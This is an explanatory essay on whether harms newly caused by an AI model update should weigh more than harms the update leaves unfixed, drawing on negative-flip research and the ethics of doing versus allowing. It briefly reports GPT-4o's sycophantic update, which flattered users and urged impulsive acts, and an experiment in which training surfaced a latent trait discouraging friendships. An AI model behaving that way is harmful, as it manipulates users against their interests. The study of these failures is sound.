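# Is it worse for a model update to harm new people than to leave existing harms unfixed?

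## What is the choice between new harms and unfixed ones?

A model update replaces a deployed AI model with a new version. The new version usually makes fewer mistakes on average, but it also makes some that the old version did not. Where mistakes can injure people, the developer has to choose between people harmed only by the old version and people who would be harmed only by the new one. The first group may be much larger, but that doesn't settle the matter for everyone, because many people think it is worse to cause a harm than to leave an equal one in place. Others think that equal harms count equally, however they come about.

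### Why updates have side effects

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. For each version, the company takes a base model, trains it to imitate a broad set of good answers, and then runs reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Engineers test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one candidate. In April 2025, one such combination made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's early assessment was that changes that had each looked beneficial alone may together have caused the sycophancy. One of them, a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, probably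 amplified it.

Training adjusts parameters that all of a model's answers share, so changing one behaviour can also change another. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, produced this effect on purpose. They trained two language models on documents about invented characters with two traits each. One character, Ducky, explained science as a playful rubber duck and also discouraged human friendships. The documents alone left both traits at or near zero. When the researchers then trained the models on only the harmless trait, the models also started urging users to let their friendships drift away. Across three characters and both models, the untrained trait appeared in 23% to 93% of test responses. It never appeared when models received the same training without the documents. The researchers created these links deliberately, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary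 updates have this effect. But the experiment does show that a developer can test a model, find no problem, and still bring out a bad trait with the next round of seemingly harmless training.

Retraining a model changes which cases it gets wrong, even when the retraining has no new aim. Training lowers the average error but does little to determine which cases the remaining errors fall on. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two image classifiers that had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting values. Each was right on 78.3% of test images, yet they disagreed on 10.4%. If each was right on half of those disagreements, replacing one classifier with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of the images, fix errors on another 5.2%, and leave accuracy unchanged.

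Yan and colleagues call a case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong a negative flip. A positive flip is the reverse, an old mistake that the new model corrects. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, give an example from the language model Qwen: asked for the loudest animal on Earth, version 2.5 correctly chose the blue whale and version 3 chose the howler monkey, although version 3 was the more accurate model overall. (The two papers compute the negative flip rate differently. Yan and colleagues divide negative flips by all cases, Sheng and Lu by the cases the old model got right, which gives a higher figure for the same update.)

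Negative flips may be unevenly spread across users. *Creating better AI partners* (Microsoft Research, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who has found a diagnosis model most helpful with her older patients. An update raises the model's accuracy from 95% to 98% across all patients but lowers it for older ones, and the doctor doesn't know. *Model ChangeLists* (Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues, 2024) found 63 subgroups on which performance got worse in six updates to commercial systems.

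### A model with a million users

Suppose a model with 1,000,000 users gives 1,000 of them dangerous medication advice, and they are injured when they follow it. The developer has an update ready that would fix 600 of these cases and leave the other 400 unfixed. It would also give dangerous advice to 200 people whom the current version advises safely. Assume all the injuries are equally bad.

| Group | Under the old version | Under the new version | Users |
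|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed by the update | Harmed | Safe | 600 |
| Harmed either way | Harmed | Harmed | 400 |
| Newly harmed | Safe | Harmed | 200 |
| Safe either way | Safe | Safe | 998,800 |

The update lowers the total from 1,000 to 600, so it is a net-positive update, meaning that it reduces total harm regardless of who is harmed. The 400 people harmed under either version don't affect the decision. The developer is choosing between 600 unfixed harms, which continue if it keeps the old version, and 200 new harms, which occur only if it releases the update.

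The numbers are invented, but this kind of failure does happen. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 15,555 health conversations from ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and had another AI model score the answers for safety. It rated about one conversation in five as high-risk, and unsafe guidance on medication or dosage was a recurring fault. The scores measure risk, and nobody followed the users to see who was harmed, so they can't provide a realistic figure to replace the 1,000. They are also a reason not to assume that an update lowers the total, because the high-risk share rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1 in all four countries. Each model served a different period, with different conversations, so the models may not have caused the rise, but the scores don't show that each upgrade made health advice safer.

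### What counts as a harm

On the counterfactual account of harm, a person suffers a harm if she is worse off than she would otherwise have been. This is the dominant account, according to the abstract of Adam Wingårdh's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (LSE, 2026), though it has many critics, including Wingårdh.

In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh distinguishes harm in one respect from harm overall. A footballer who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal is harmed in one respect, but her bonus may leave her better off overall. An update might likewise worsen a user's medication advice and improve everything else she uses the model for. In the example, the 200 are worse off overall.

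An update may also cause inconvenience. People may dislike the new tone, have to reword requests that used to work, or get the wrong pictures when they search their photo collection. The counterfactual account, read literally, would class these as very small harms. Here, "harm" means only a serious setback, such as an injury or the loss of a livelihood, because the question about updates is compelling only for setbacks of that kind. Most negative flips, including the howler monkey example, are therefore not harms.

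If the developer withholds the update, the 600 are also worse off than they would have been with it, so the definition by itself gives no reason to favour either group. Calling the 200 harms "new" and the 600 "unfixed" already treats the old version as the starting point, and whether the starting point should matter is a large part of the dispute.

### The penalty weight

Let λ, the penalty weight, be the number of unfixed harms that one equally bad new harm counts for. If λ is 1, new harms carry no extra weight. If λ is 2, the developer should accept one new harm only to remove more than two old ones. In the example the balance favours release when

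600 > 200λ,

that is, when λ is below 3. At exactly 3 the two sides are level, and above 3 the developer should keep the old version. For any update, the break-even value is the number of harms fixed divided by the number of new ones. An update that fixed 600 and newly harmed 20 would have a break-even value of 30, so even someone who gave new harms great weight could release it. With 500 new harms the value would be 1.2. That update would still be net-positive, and a slight extra weight would be enough to block it.

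The title question is whether λ is greater than 1. The release decision depends on whether λ is greater than the break-even value, here 3, so two people can disagree about the title question and still agree on whether to release the update. Someone who gives a new harm twice the weight of an unfixed one compares 600 for the fixed harms with 400 for the new ones and releases the update, as does someone who gives new harms no extra weight.

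Engineers have used a similar quantity for some years. In *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021), Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues ask when a new model's answer should replace the old one in a large collection of stored predictions, such as tags on private photos. They assign a penalty to a negative flip (a correct label becomes wrong) and a reward to a positive flip (a wrong label becomes correct). Their rule replaces a stored label only if the new label is more probable than the old one by a factor larger than the ratio of the penalty to the reward. They set the penalty higher because an average improvement is little consolation to a user whose own predictions got worse.

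That ratio has the same form as λ, but it includes effects, such as lost trust, that belong in the count of harms. If the doctor with the older patients trusts the model so much that she misses its new mistakes, each of those mistakes does more damage than an old one she would have caught. That extra damage should raise the count of 200. λ applies only after that count, and measures whether a new harm weighs more than an unfixed harm of exactly the same size.

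### Three kinds of answer

One view is that new harms count the same as unfixed ones, so λ is 1. The developer should then release the update or keep the old version, whichever leaves less harm. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, generally hold that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and would release this update.

Others give new harms more weight but still allow a trade, so λ is a finite number above 1. The best-known ground for this is the doctrine of doing and allowing, the view that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing equal harm, other things being equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* attributes this reading to the philosopher Warren Quinn. He thought people's right not to be harmed is stronger than their right to be helped, and so takes more to override. He didn't think doing harm is worse in itself. A λ of 3 would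 then mean that a new poisoning needs three times the justification of leaving an existing one unfixed, even if the victims are equally sick. The doctrine supports a higher λ for updates only if releasing one counts as doing harm and keeping the old version counts as allowing it, which is debatable.

The remaining view is that fixing old harms never justifies causing new ones. It fits the economic concept of a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The example is not a Pareto improvement because it newly harms 200 people, and it wouldn't be one even if it newly harmed only one. No finite λ can express this view, because an update that fixes enough old harms would pass under any finite λ. Engineers can apply a similar rule in training. In one formulation by Xie and colleagues, which *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct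 Answers* (2026) takes up, the developer trains the new model under the constraint that the negative flip rate be zero or stay below a fixed cap. As Yan and colleagues point out, a developer can reach zero by simply copying the old model, which improves nothing. A cap is a compromise because it permits some new harms, but unlike a weight, it limits them no matter how many old harms the update fixes. With a cap of 100 new harms, the example would fail because it causes 200.

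Philosophers who believe in strict duties divide along similar lines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, absolutists think a moral prohibition holds whatever the consequences, while threshold deontologists think it holds until the consequences of obeying it become dire enough, after which consequences decide. If the threshold is a fixed amount of harm, the number of users matters. With a thousand times as many users, the update would fix 600,000 cases and newly harm 200,000 people. The ratio would still be 3 to 1, so λ would give the same verdict, but the larger case may cross a threshold that the smaller one didn't reach. In another version, the threshold rises with the gravity of the wrong. The encyclopedia notes that this version may give the same verdicts as a consequentialism that puts extra weight on what the agent herself does, which would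 make it equivalent to using a finite λ.

### Delay, repair and running both versions

Instead of releasing the update immediately or abandoning it, developers can delay it and test further, although every week of delay leaves the 600 exposed to advice that the update would have corrected. They can also release the update and reverse it if it goes badly, which limits the damage but doesn't help anyone already hurt. OpenAI finished rolling out the sycophantic GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began restoring the previous version on April 28, a process that took about a day.

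A developer can try to repair the update before releasing it. Microsoft Research proposed adding a term to the training objective that penalises new errors on cases the old model got right. In its tests on data from three high-stakes fields, developers could gain some compatibility with the old version with little loss of accuracy, but further gains reduced accuracy more. Repair may be harder when the update has changed a language model's general character. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) studied behaviour that spreads from the subject of training to unrelated subjects. It reports that, when training updated the whole model, adjusting the training settings generally could not limit this spread without also limiting what the developer wanted the model to learn.

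Serving two versions at once could remove the dilemma. If the developer could identify the 200 in advance and keep them on the old version, the update would fix 600 cases and harm nobody new, which all three views would accept. Sheng and Lu tried something close to this. They ranked requests by how likely the new model was to introduce an error, and sent the riskiest 10% back to the old model. But some of those were requests that the new model had learned to answer correctly. Only one of the three cases they discuss showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points.

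Imperfect sorting can still change the decision. Suppose the developer returns 100 of the 200 to the old version, but also returns 60 of the 600 by mistake. The update then fixes 540 cases and newly harms 100 people, so the break-even value of λ rises from 3 to 5.4.

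## How often do updates break what used to work, and can a developer tell for whom?

The 600 fixed harms and 200 new ones in the example are invented. A developer would have to measure both numbers to find the break-even value of λ for a real update. The closest thing researchers have measured is negative flips on benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with known answers. A flip on a maths question harms nobody, but flip rates show how many questions an updated model can newly get wrong even when its average score improves.

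### Flip rates in recent updates

In August 2026, Sheng and Lu published measurements of five updates to open models, whose weights anyone can download. The models have 7 to 9 billion parameters. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice tests, GSM8K contains school maths problems, MATH contains harder ones, and HumanEval and MBPP ask for short programs, which the researchers checked with automatic tests. Each model answered each question once, always choosing the most probable next word, so a rerun would give the same answer. The table gives the number of negative flips out of the questions the old version got right.

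| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 → 3 | Llama 3 → 3.1 | Mistral 0.2 → 0.3 | Qwen 2 → 2.5 | Gemma 1.1 → 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) | 277 of 951 (29.1%) | 234 of 826 (28.3%) | 274 of 999 (27.4%) | 217 of 880 (24.7%) |
| GPQA | 61 of 147 (41.5%) | 40 of 136 (29.4%) | 38 of 126 (30.2%) | 61 of 136 (44.9%) | 60 of 127 (47.2%) |
| GSM8K | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) | 85 of 1,047 (8.1%) | 132 of 559 (23.6%) | 45 of 1,075 (4.2%) | 32 of 657 (4.9%) |
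| MATH | 180 of 3,437 (5.2%) | 228 of 1,139 (20.0%) | 248 of 449 (55.2%) | 152 of 2,510 (6.1%) | 115 of 650 (17.7%) |
| HumanEval | 15 of 125 (12.0%) | 17 of 86 (19.8%) | 10 of 43 (23.3%) | 12 of 115 (10.4%) | 17 of 67 (25.4%) |
| MBPP | 40 of 296 (13.5%) | 26 of 257 (10.1%) | 17 of 121 (14.0%) | 29 of 248 (11.7%) | 24 of 186 (12.9%) |

Accuracy rose in 29 of these 30 comparisons. The exception was Llama on MMLU-Pro, where it fell by 0.6 percentage points. Even so, every update lost about a quarter or more of the old version's correct answers on MMLU-Pro. The rates are lowest where the new version gets nearly everything right, as Qwen 3 does on school maths, because few errors remain that could be flips. The highest rate belongs to Mistral on MATH, where the old version was weak and the new one barely better. (The researchers also tested the move from Llama 2 to Llama 3, but treated it separately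 because the new model was so much stronger.)

These models are small and answered without the extended reasoning that leading models now use, so the rates may not hold for the systems most people talk to. The programming rates are also imprecise because some are based on as few as ten flips.

The number of answers each update fixed can be estimated from its change in accuracy and the number it broke. Qwen 3 scored 2.1 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 on 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions, a net gain of about 63 answers. Since it broke 365, it must have fixed about 428. If every wrong answer were an equally bad harm, the break-even λ would be about 1.2. It would also be 1.2 for Mistral, 1.9 for the earlier Qwen update and 3.0 for Gemma. For Llama it would be 0.9, because that update broke more answers than it fixed on this benchmark. When an update brings only a small improvement, a small extra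 weight on new harms can be enough to block it.

### Two definitions of the flip rate

Published flip rates are easy to misread because some researchers divide by the number of cases the old version got right and others divide by all cases. The 365 flips in the Qwen 3 update are 29.3% of the 1,245 questions the old version got right, but 12.2% of all 3,000 questions. Yan and colleagues, who introduced the measure in 2020, would have reported the second figure. The second rate equals the first multiplied by the old model's accuracy, so the two differ most when the old model was poor.

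The first figure is more useful to a user whom the old version served well, because it measures her chance of losing a correct answer. Finding the break-even λ from either figure also requires the number of fixes.

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) compared successive versions of several language models fine-tuned for the same tasks. Moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of language understanding, from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of all questions were negative flips, which the old model answered correctly and the new one got wrong. Across the updates, smaller improvements came with more flips. Updates that add new abilities may also be prone to flips. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that flips in image classifiers are most likely when an update adds categories, because the correct label's lead over the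 others shrinks and a slight shift can change even a confident answer.

An update can cause flips without changing the language model. Many systems first search a collection of documents, then give the best passages to a model, which writes the answer. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced BM25, a long-established keyword-matching method, with three newer search models. On three collections of questions, each newer model found a relevant passage more often than BM25 did. But when only the top result counted, the newer models failed on 8.6% to 37.5% of the questions on which BM25 had succeeded. When the top ten counted, they failed on 1.9% to 12.4%.

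Those figures depend on what counts as success. Questions in HotpotQA, one of the three collections, draw on more than one passage. If one relevant passage in the top ten is enough, the new models lost at most 2.4% of BM25's successes there. If the search has to return all the relevant passages, the loss was between 12.3% and 17.3%. A developer who uses a lenient definition of success will therefore overlook many of the new version's failures.

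### Flips and sampling noise

Chatbots usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Suppose two versions each get a question right 80% of the time. If a tester asks each version once, there is a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) that the old version is right and the new one wrong, which the tester would record as a negative flip even though the new version is just as accurate on that question.

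Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, borrowed a remedy from clinical psychology. Therapists use the Reliable Change Index to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than the measurement error of the test. Cacioli asked each model version the same 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each and recorded the share of correct answers, p. The index for a question is

RCI = (p_new − p_old) / S,

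where S is the typical difference that noise alone would produce between the two versions. Cacioli counted a change as reliable if the index was above 1.96 or below −1.96.

For the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, Cacioli compared this method with the usual one, in which each version answers once with its most probable words. The single answers showed changes on 329 questions, but 83 of these changes were no larger than random variation, and they missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. For instance, a model's accuracy on a question might fall from 90% to 60% while its most probable answer stays correct. A single test would show no change, but users would get the wrong answer four times as often.

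Noise makes individual flips uncertain, but it doesn't account for most of them. In the update from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, 306 questions reliably improved and 254 reliably got worse. Cacioli's threshold is lenient, because a shift of two answers in ten passes it. A question that both versions get right half the time would shift that much by chance about half the time. But 84% of the changed Qwen questions shifted by at least four answers in ten, and half of them by nine or more.

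Cacioli also shuffled the version labels and found that the 254 losses were no more than chance could produce. If each of the 560 changed questions were equally likely to have improved or got worse, there would be about 280 losses on average, and chance would rarely produce more than 299, the limit Cacioli used. The check shows only that losses did not outnumber gains by more than chance would allow, not that the losses were noise.

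The losses also clustered by subject. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 both improved in economics and psychology, but Llama improved in law and got worse in physics, while Qwen improved in physics and got worse in law. The Qwen update raised average accuracy by 2.8 points, but someone who used the model for legal questions would have been worse off.

### Predicting which answers will flip

If a developer could tell which requests were about to flip, it could send just those to the old model or to a person. Sheng and Lu tested several signals that a developer can compute while the models are running. One is the new model's confidence, the probability it gives its own answer. Others compare the two versions, such as how much less probable the new answer is under the old model, or how far the model's internal representation of the same text has moved. Sheng and Lu scored each signal by the chance that it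 ranks a randomly chosen flip above a randomly chosen answer that stayed correct. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

No signal was best in every case. Confidence did well on multiple choice, scoring 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro, and was usually enough for school maths. On programming and the harder maths problems, adding a comparison between the versions helped most often, but not for every update. For Gemma on HumanEval, confidence scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Combining signals rarely worked better than using the best one alone.

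The flips were also not simply the questions that the old model had found hard. The old model's low confidence predicted flips fairly well on MMLU-Pro, with scores of 0.74 to 0.84, but less well on HumanEval, with scores of 0.44 to 0.64.

These scores also depend on knowing which answers the old model got right, which a developer usually doesn't know for real requests. When Sheng and Lu scored confidence on MMLU-Pro without that knowledge, the scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. This is probably because many of the questions on which the new model has low confidence are ones that both versions get wrong, and sending those back to the old version doesn't help.

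### Reducing flips, and what it costs

Developers can reduce negative flips by changing how they train the new model. Yan and colleagues penalised a new image classifier during training for departing from the old one's outputs, more heavily on images the old one had labelled correctly. Negative flips fell from 6.44% to 2.35% of all images, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging the outputs of many separately trained networks reduced negative flips further, to 1.70%, and also lowered the error rate. But it took 187 million parameters instead of 12 million, which Yan and colleagues considered impractical for large-scale use.

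Echterhoff and colleagues adapted the idea to language models by training a small set of extra weights for the new model. For each word, training kept the model close to the new version if it already predicted that word correctly, and pulled it towards the old version if it didn't. For the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this cut flips on HellaSwag by 40%, and accuracy rose by 6.6 points.

The method worked less well when the old model performed poorly. Phi 1, a small model from Microsoft, solved only 3.4% of the school maths problems. Making its successor behave more like it reduced flips by 2% but lowered the successor's accuracy from 30.0% to 27.0%. Echterhoff and colleagues also warn that the method may carry over the old model's biases, though they did not test this. If it does, a developer who uses it to avoid new harms would also leave some existing harms unfixed.

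A cheaper method is to mix the two models' weights. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, trained the new model starting from the old one and then set every weight to

α × old weight + (1 − α) × new weight.

The mixed model is the same as the new model when α is 0 and the old one when α is 1. In tests on classifying short texts, mixing cut flips by up to a factor of three while keeping the new model's accuracy, and in all but one experiment some α above 0 achieved both. The result is a single model, so it takes no extra compute to run. But if α is too high, the old mistakes return. The method also needs two models with the same structure, so it could not mix Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, whose internal dimensions differ.

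Keeping both versions in service costs more, and signals that compare the two versions require both to process each request. In Sheng and Lu's test of sending risky requests back to the old model, these signals caught only 27% to 31% of the flips. In the two cases without a clear gain, accuracy changed by −0.3 and 0 percentage points. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so a developer choosing in advance should expect to do worse.

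The same approach is more certain in search systems, because a developer can pass on the results of both the old and new searches. If the language model receives the top ten passages from each, it gets everything the old search would have found, so retrieval cannot have negative flips. The model may have to process twenty passages instead of ten.

Irankhah and Arif also merged the two rankings and kept only ten passages, and the right choice in this case can depend on λ. On Natural Questions, a set of questions answerable from Wikipedia, the new search model BGE fixed 1,274 of BM25's failures and broke 97 of its successes. The merged ranking fixed 896 and broke 23. Merging therefore avoided 74 losses but gave up 378 fixes, about five for each loss avoided. If every failed search were equally harmful, a developer with λ below about 5 should use BGE alone, and one with a higher λ should merge.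 On HotpotQA, merging BGE with BM25 reduced the losses and increased the net gain, so there was no such trade-off.

### What an A/B test leaves open

So far, "broken" has meant a wrong answer or a failed search. To find out how an update affects people, companies usually run an A/B test. They give the new version to a random half of their users, leave the rest on the old one, and compare the outcomes. In the example with a million users, the old version would injure about 500 people in its half and the new version about 300 in its half. The developer could correctly infer that the old version would injure about 1,000 people if everyone had it, and the new version about 600.

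But it could not tell who the 600 are. If the old version would have injured all of them too, the update fixes 400 cases and newly harms nobody. If the old version would have kept all of them safe, the update fixes 1,000 cases and newly harms 600 people. Each person is in only one half of the test, so both possibilities, and everything in between, would produce the same results.

In general, let p be the share of users harmed under the old version and q the share harmed under the new one. The newly harmed share then lies between

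max(0, q − p) and min(q, 1 − p).

If the new version harms more people than the old one, at least that many extra people must be newly harmed, which sets the lower limit. Everyone newly harmed must be both harmed by the new version, a share of q, and safe under the old one, a share of 1 − p, so the upper limit is the smaller of these shares. In the example, p is 0.1% and q is 0.06%, so between 0 and 600 people are newly harmed.

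Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proved that such data cannot give tighter limits than these, even with an unlimited number of users. In his example, half of a website's users click on something under either design. The change might have affected nobody, or it might have made half the users start clicking and the other half stop. An exact count is possible only in unusual cases, such as when everyone in a group would have the same outcome under one of the versions.

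This matters only to people who give new harms extra weight. If n people are newly harmed, the update fixes n + 400 cases, and the balance favours release when

n + 400 > λn.

If λ is 1, this holds whatever n is, so the developer can decide from the A/B test alone. It also holds for every possible n if λ is below about 1.67, because even 600 new harms would then come with enough fixes. If λ is higher, the decision depends on n, which the developer cannot learn from the test.

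Kallus shows that developers can narrow the range with what they know about their users. Suppose 100,000 of the million users are over 70. The old version injures 100 of them and the new one 250, while injuries among everyone else fall from 900 to 350. The totals are still 1,000 and 600. But since injuries among the older users rose by 150, at least 150 people must be newly harmed. Anyone whose λ is above 3.67 (550 fixes divided by 150 new harms) now knows enough to reject the update.

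The upper limit is still 600. The developer can lower it only by finding a group in which the old version already harms so many people that few are left to be newly harmed. This is hard for rare injuries like those in the example, because such groups may be too small or too difficult to identify.

An AI developer can run the old and new versions of a model on the same stored request, whereas a drug tester can't observe the same patient both taking a drug and not taking it. The developer can therefore see which answers changed from safe to dangerous, or the reverse. If only 300 users would have received safe advice from the old version and dangerous advice from the new one, then at most 300 people are newly harmed by that advice. Because of sampling noise, the developer would have to run each request several times to establish this.

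It still would not show what happens to people. One user might follow the dangerous advice, another might check with a pharmacist, and a third might ask a follow-up question that isn't in the records for either version, because the conversation would have gone differently. Similarly, when Irankhah and Arif gave the passages retrieved by the search systems to a language model, only some of the failed searches led to a wrong answer where the old search had led to a right one.

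### Should individual harm guide the decision at all?

Some statisticians doubt that decisions should depend on a number that nobody can observe. *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) contrasts the counterfactual account of harm with an "interventionist" one, under which a treatment harms a patient if patients with the same relevant known characteristics do worse on average with it than without it. The update in the example harms 200 people on the counterfactual account, but nobody on the interventionist one if the developer knows nothing that distinguishes one user from another. If the developer knows users' ages, and injuries among the over-70s rise from 100 to 250, the update harms that whole group on the interventionist account. People who lose by a change therefore count on this account, but only as members of a group that the developer can identify.

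Sarvet and Stensrud say that they promote neither approach, but most of their points count against the counterfactual one. They observe that more people will generally die if policymakers give extra weight to deaths caused by treatment, which is true almost by definition. A developer with a λ of 4 would keep the old version in the example, and 400 more people would be injured. But someone who thinks that new harms weigh more has already accepted that more people may be harmed overall, so this point is unlikely to change their mind.

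Their other objection is harder to answer. When a patient dies after treatment, there is almost never evidence of whether she would have lived without it. So nobody can check afterwards whether a policy caused few new harms or many, and a government that relied on such counts would be imposing a belief the public cannot test. The objection is weaker for AI updates, because developers can at least compare the two versions' answers, but it still applies to injuries.

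Gelman and Mikhaeil offer an odder example in *Russian roulette* (2024). A player is forced to play with a six-chamber gun or a seven-chamber gun, each loaded with one bullet, and starts with the six-chamber gun. Switching lowers the risk of death from 1 in 6 to 1 in 7, so out of 42 players, on average 7 would die with the first gun and 6 with the second. If the two outcomes are independent, 6 of the 42 would die only with the first gun, 5 only with the second, and 1 with either. Switching therefore saves six people and kills five others, so the break-even λ is 1.2, and with a λ of 2 everyone should keep the more dangerous gun.

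The verdict also depends on how many of the same people would die with either gun, even though this overlap doesn't affect anyone's odds. If everyone who would die with the second gun would also have died with the first, switching would kill nobody new and would be allowed at any λ. Suppose instead that the outcomes are independent and the player swaps the six-chamber gun for an identical one. Out of 36 players, 5 would die only with the first gun and 5 only with the second, so the swap is forbidden at any λ above 1 even though it changes nobody's risk.

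A language model that answers partly at random is in the same position. If a developer ran the same version twice on the same requests, some answers would get worse and others better, and a rule with λ above 1 would count the second run as a bad update. Anyone who wants to give new harms extra weight should first subtract the flips that would occur between two runs of the old version.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) defends the counterfactual approach against critics who argued that it breaks the standard axioms of rational choice. The paper proves that the approach satisfies those axioms, provided that people's preferences cover what would have happened as well as what did. A person can therefore consistently hold that a death the player would otherwise have escaped is worse than one that would have happened anyway.

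They also argue that the roulette result looks reasonable in other settings. Suppose a judge must choose between releasing an arrested person and demanding cash bail, and the risk of a new arrest before trial is 1 in 6 after release and 1 in 7 with bail. Under the same independence assumption, bail prevents a new arrest for about 14% of people and causes one for about 12%. A judge might well choose release, because it is worse for the state to cause harm by coercion than to miss a chance to prevent it.

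But the bail example doesn't isolate the point in dispute. Bail may put people in jail, which is bad for them whether or not it affects later arrests, so a judge could choose release without giving new harms any extra weight. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary drawback of using a treatment can reverse the roulette verdict too. For updates, the equivalent would be the disruption that every user suffers when a model changes, which belongs in the count of harms and not in λ.

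A further problem can arise when there are more than two options. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, imagine three ways of dealing with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made the patient ill:

- With no treatment, a sixth of patients die within a year and the rest stay infected.
- With strong antibiotics, half are cured with side effects and half develop a form of the disease that resists even strong drugs.
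- With weak antibiotics, a sixth are cured without side effects and the rest develop a form that resists weak drugs.

Suppose a doctor switches treatments whenever at least as many patients would gain as lose. The doctor would switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, since at least half of the patients do better on them, and then from strong antibiotics to weak ones for the same reason. But at least two thirds of patients do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics, so two apparent improvements have led to a worse option than no treatment.

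The circle appears because the doctor counts patients and ignores how much each one gains or loses. It can't appear in the example of the million users, where all injuries are equally bad. With a λ of 1 or more, a developer accepts an update only if it lowers the total number of injuries, so a series of accepted updates can't lead back to where it began. But a developer that counts flips and ignores their seriousness could make the doctor's mistake, by treating a wrong answer about a loud animal like a wrong answer about a dose.

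Several supporters of giving new harms extra weight appeal to the medical maxim "first, do no harm". In *The Application Matters*, an essay from May 2026, Mikhaeil argues that the maxim cannot support their view. The maxim isn't in the Hippocratic Oath, and a 2005 paper by Cedric Smith, which Mikhaeil cites, traces it to a seventeenth-century English physician. Taken literally, it would rule out almost every effective drug. A similar line in the ancient Hippocratic writings tells physicians "to help, or at least to do no harm". Mikhaeil reads this as one physician's commitment to one patient, not a formula for weighing deaths across a population.

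If he is right, the maxim gives little guidance on updates, because a developer that releases one model to a million strangers has no such relationship with any of them. λ could still differ from 1, since a harm might weigh more for reasons unrelated to medicine.

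## Why would doing harm be harder to justify than allowing it?

The main philosophical argument for a λ above 1 rests on the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing equal harm when other things are equal, including the agent's motives and the sacrifice she would have to make to avoid the harm. Jacob Blair (2015) gives an example in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of a book defending the doctrine. You may leave a child to drown if a rescue would kill you, but you may not push a child into a pond to save your own life, even though the child dies and you survive in both cases.

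The doctrine doesn't imply that every killing is worse than every letting die, because how much it takes to justify an act is separate from how bad the act is when nothing justifies it. Quinn (1989) explained this in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* with an example reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The police need less justification than an ordinary citizen to enter your home without permission, but an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse than one by a citizen. If λ measures only justification, a developer that left 600 people exposed out of laziness could deserve as much blame as one that carelessly injured 600 others.

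### The hospital and the gas

Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), which started the modern debate, describes a case much like a net-positive update. Five hospital patients will die unless the staff make a certain gas, but making it releases lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom the staff can't move. Foot compares this with a case where a drug is in short supply, and one patient needs all of it to survive while five others need a fifth each. Both hospitals must choose between one death and five. Foot thought that the doctors should give the drug to the five, but that the staff may not make the gas.

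The death from the fumes would be a side effect, of no use to anyone. The doctrine of double effect sometimes permits causing a harm that one foresees but does not intend. The doctrine can't explain why the gas differs from the drug, because neither hospital intends anyone to die. Foot concluded that the important difference is between injuring people and failing to aid them. The new harms from an update are also side effects, so if she is right, a developer can't justify them just by saying it didn't intend them.

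In a reply to Foot's essay, Elizabeth Anscombe disagreed about the drug. She argued that if the doctor gives all of it to one patient, none of the other five can claim that the doctor owed it to him, and nobody has wasted it. The doctor is free to save the five, but wrongs nobody by saving the one. On this view, a developer that kept the old version for the sake of the 200 might wrong none of the 600. Anyone who uses λ assumes, as Foot did, that the numbers matter.

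### Rights, bodies and belongings

In *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot explains the difference between the gas and the drug in terms of rights. A right against interference requires other people to leave someone alone, whereas a right to aid requires them to provide something. Killing someone normally violates the right against interference, because it starts a new sequence of events that ends in death. Letting someone die violates at most a right to aid. Interfering is typically harder to justify than withholding aid, so the needs of five patients can outweigh one patient's claim to a drug without outweighing another patient's claim not to breathe poison.

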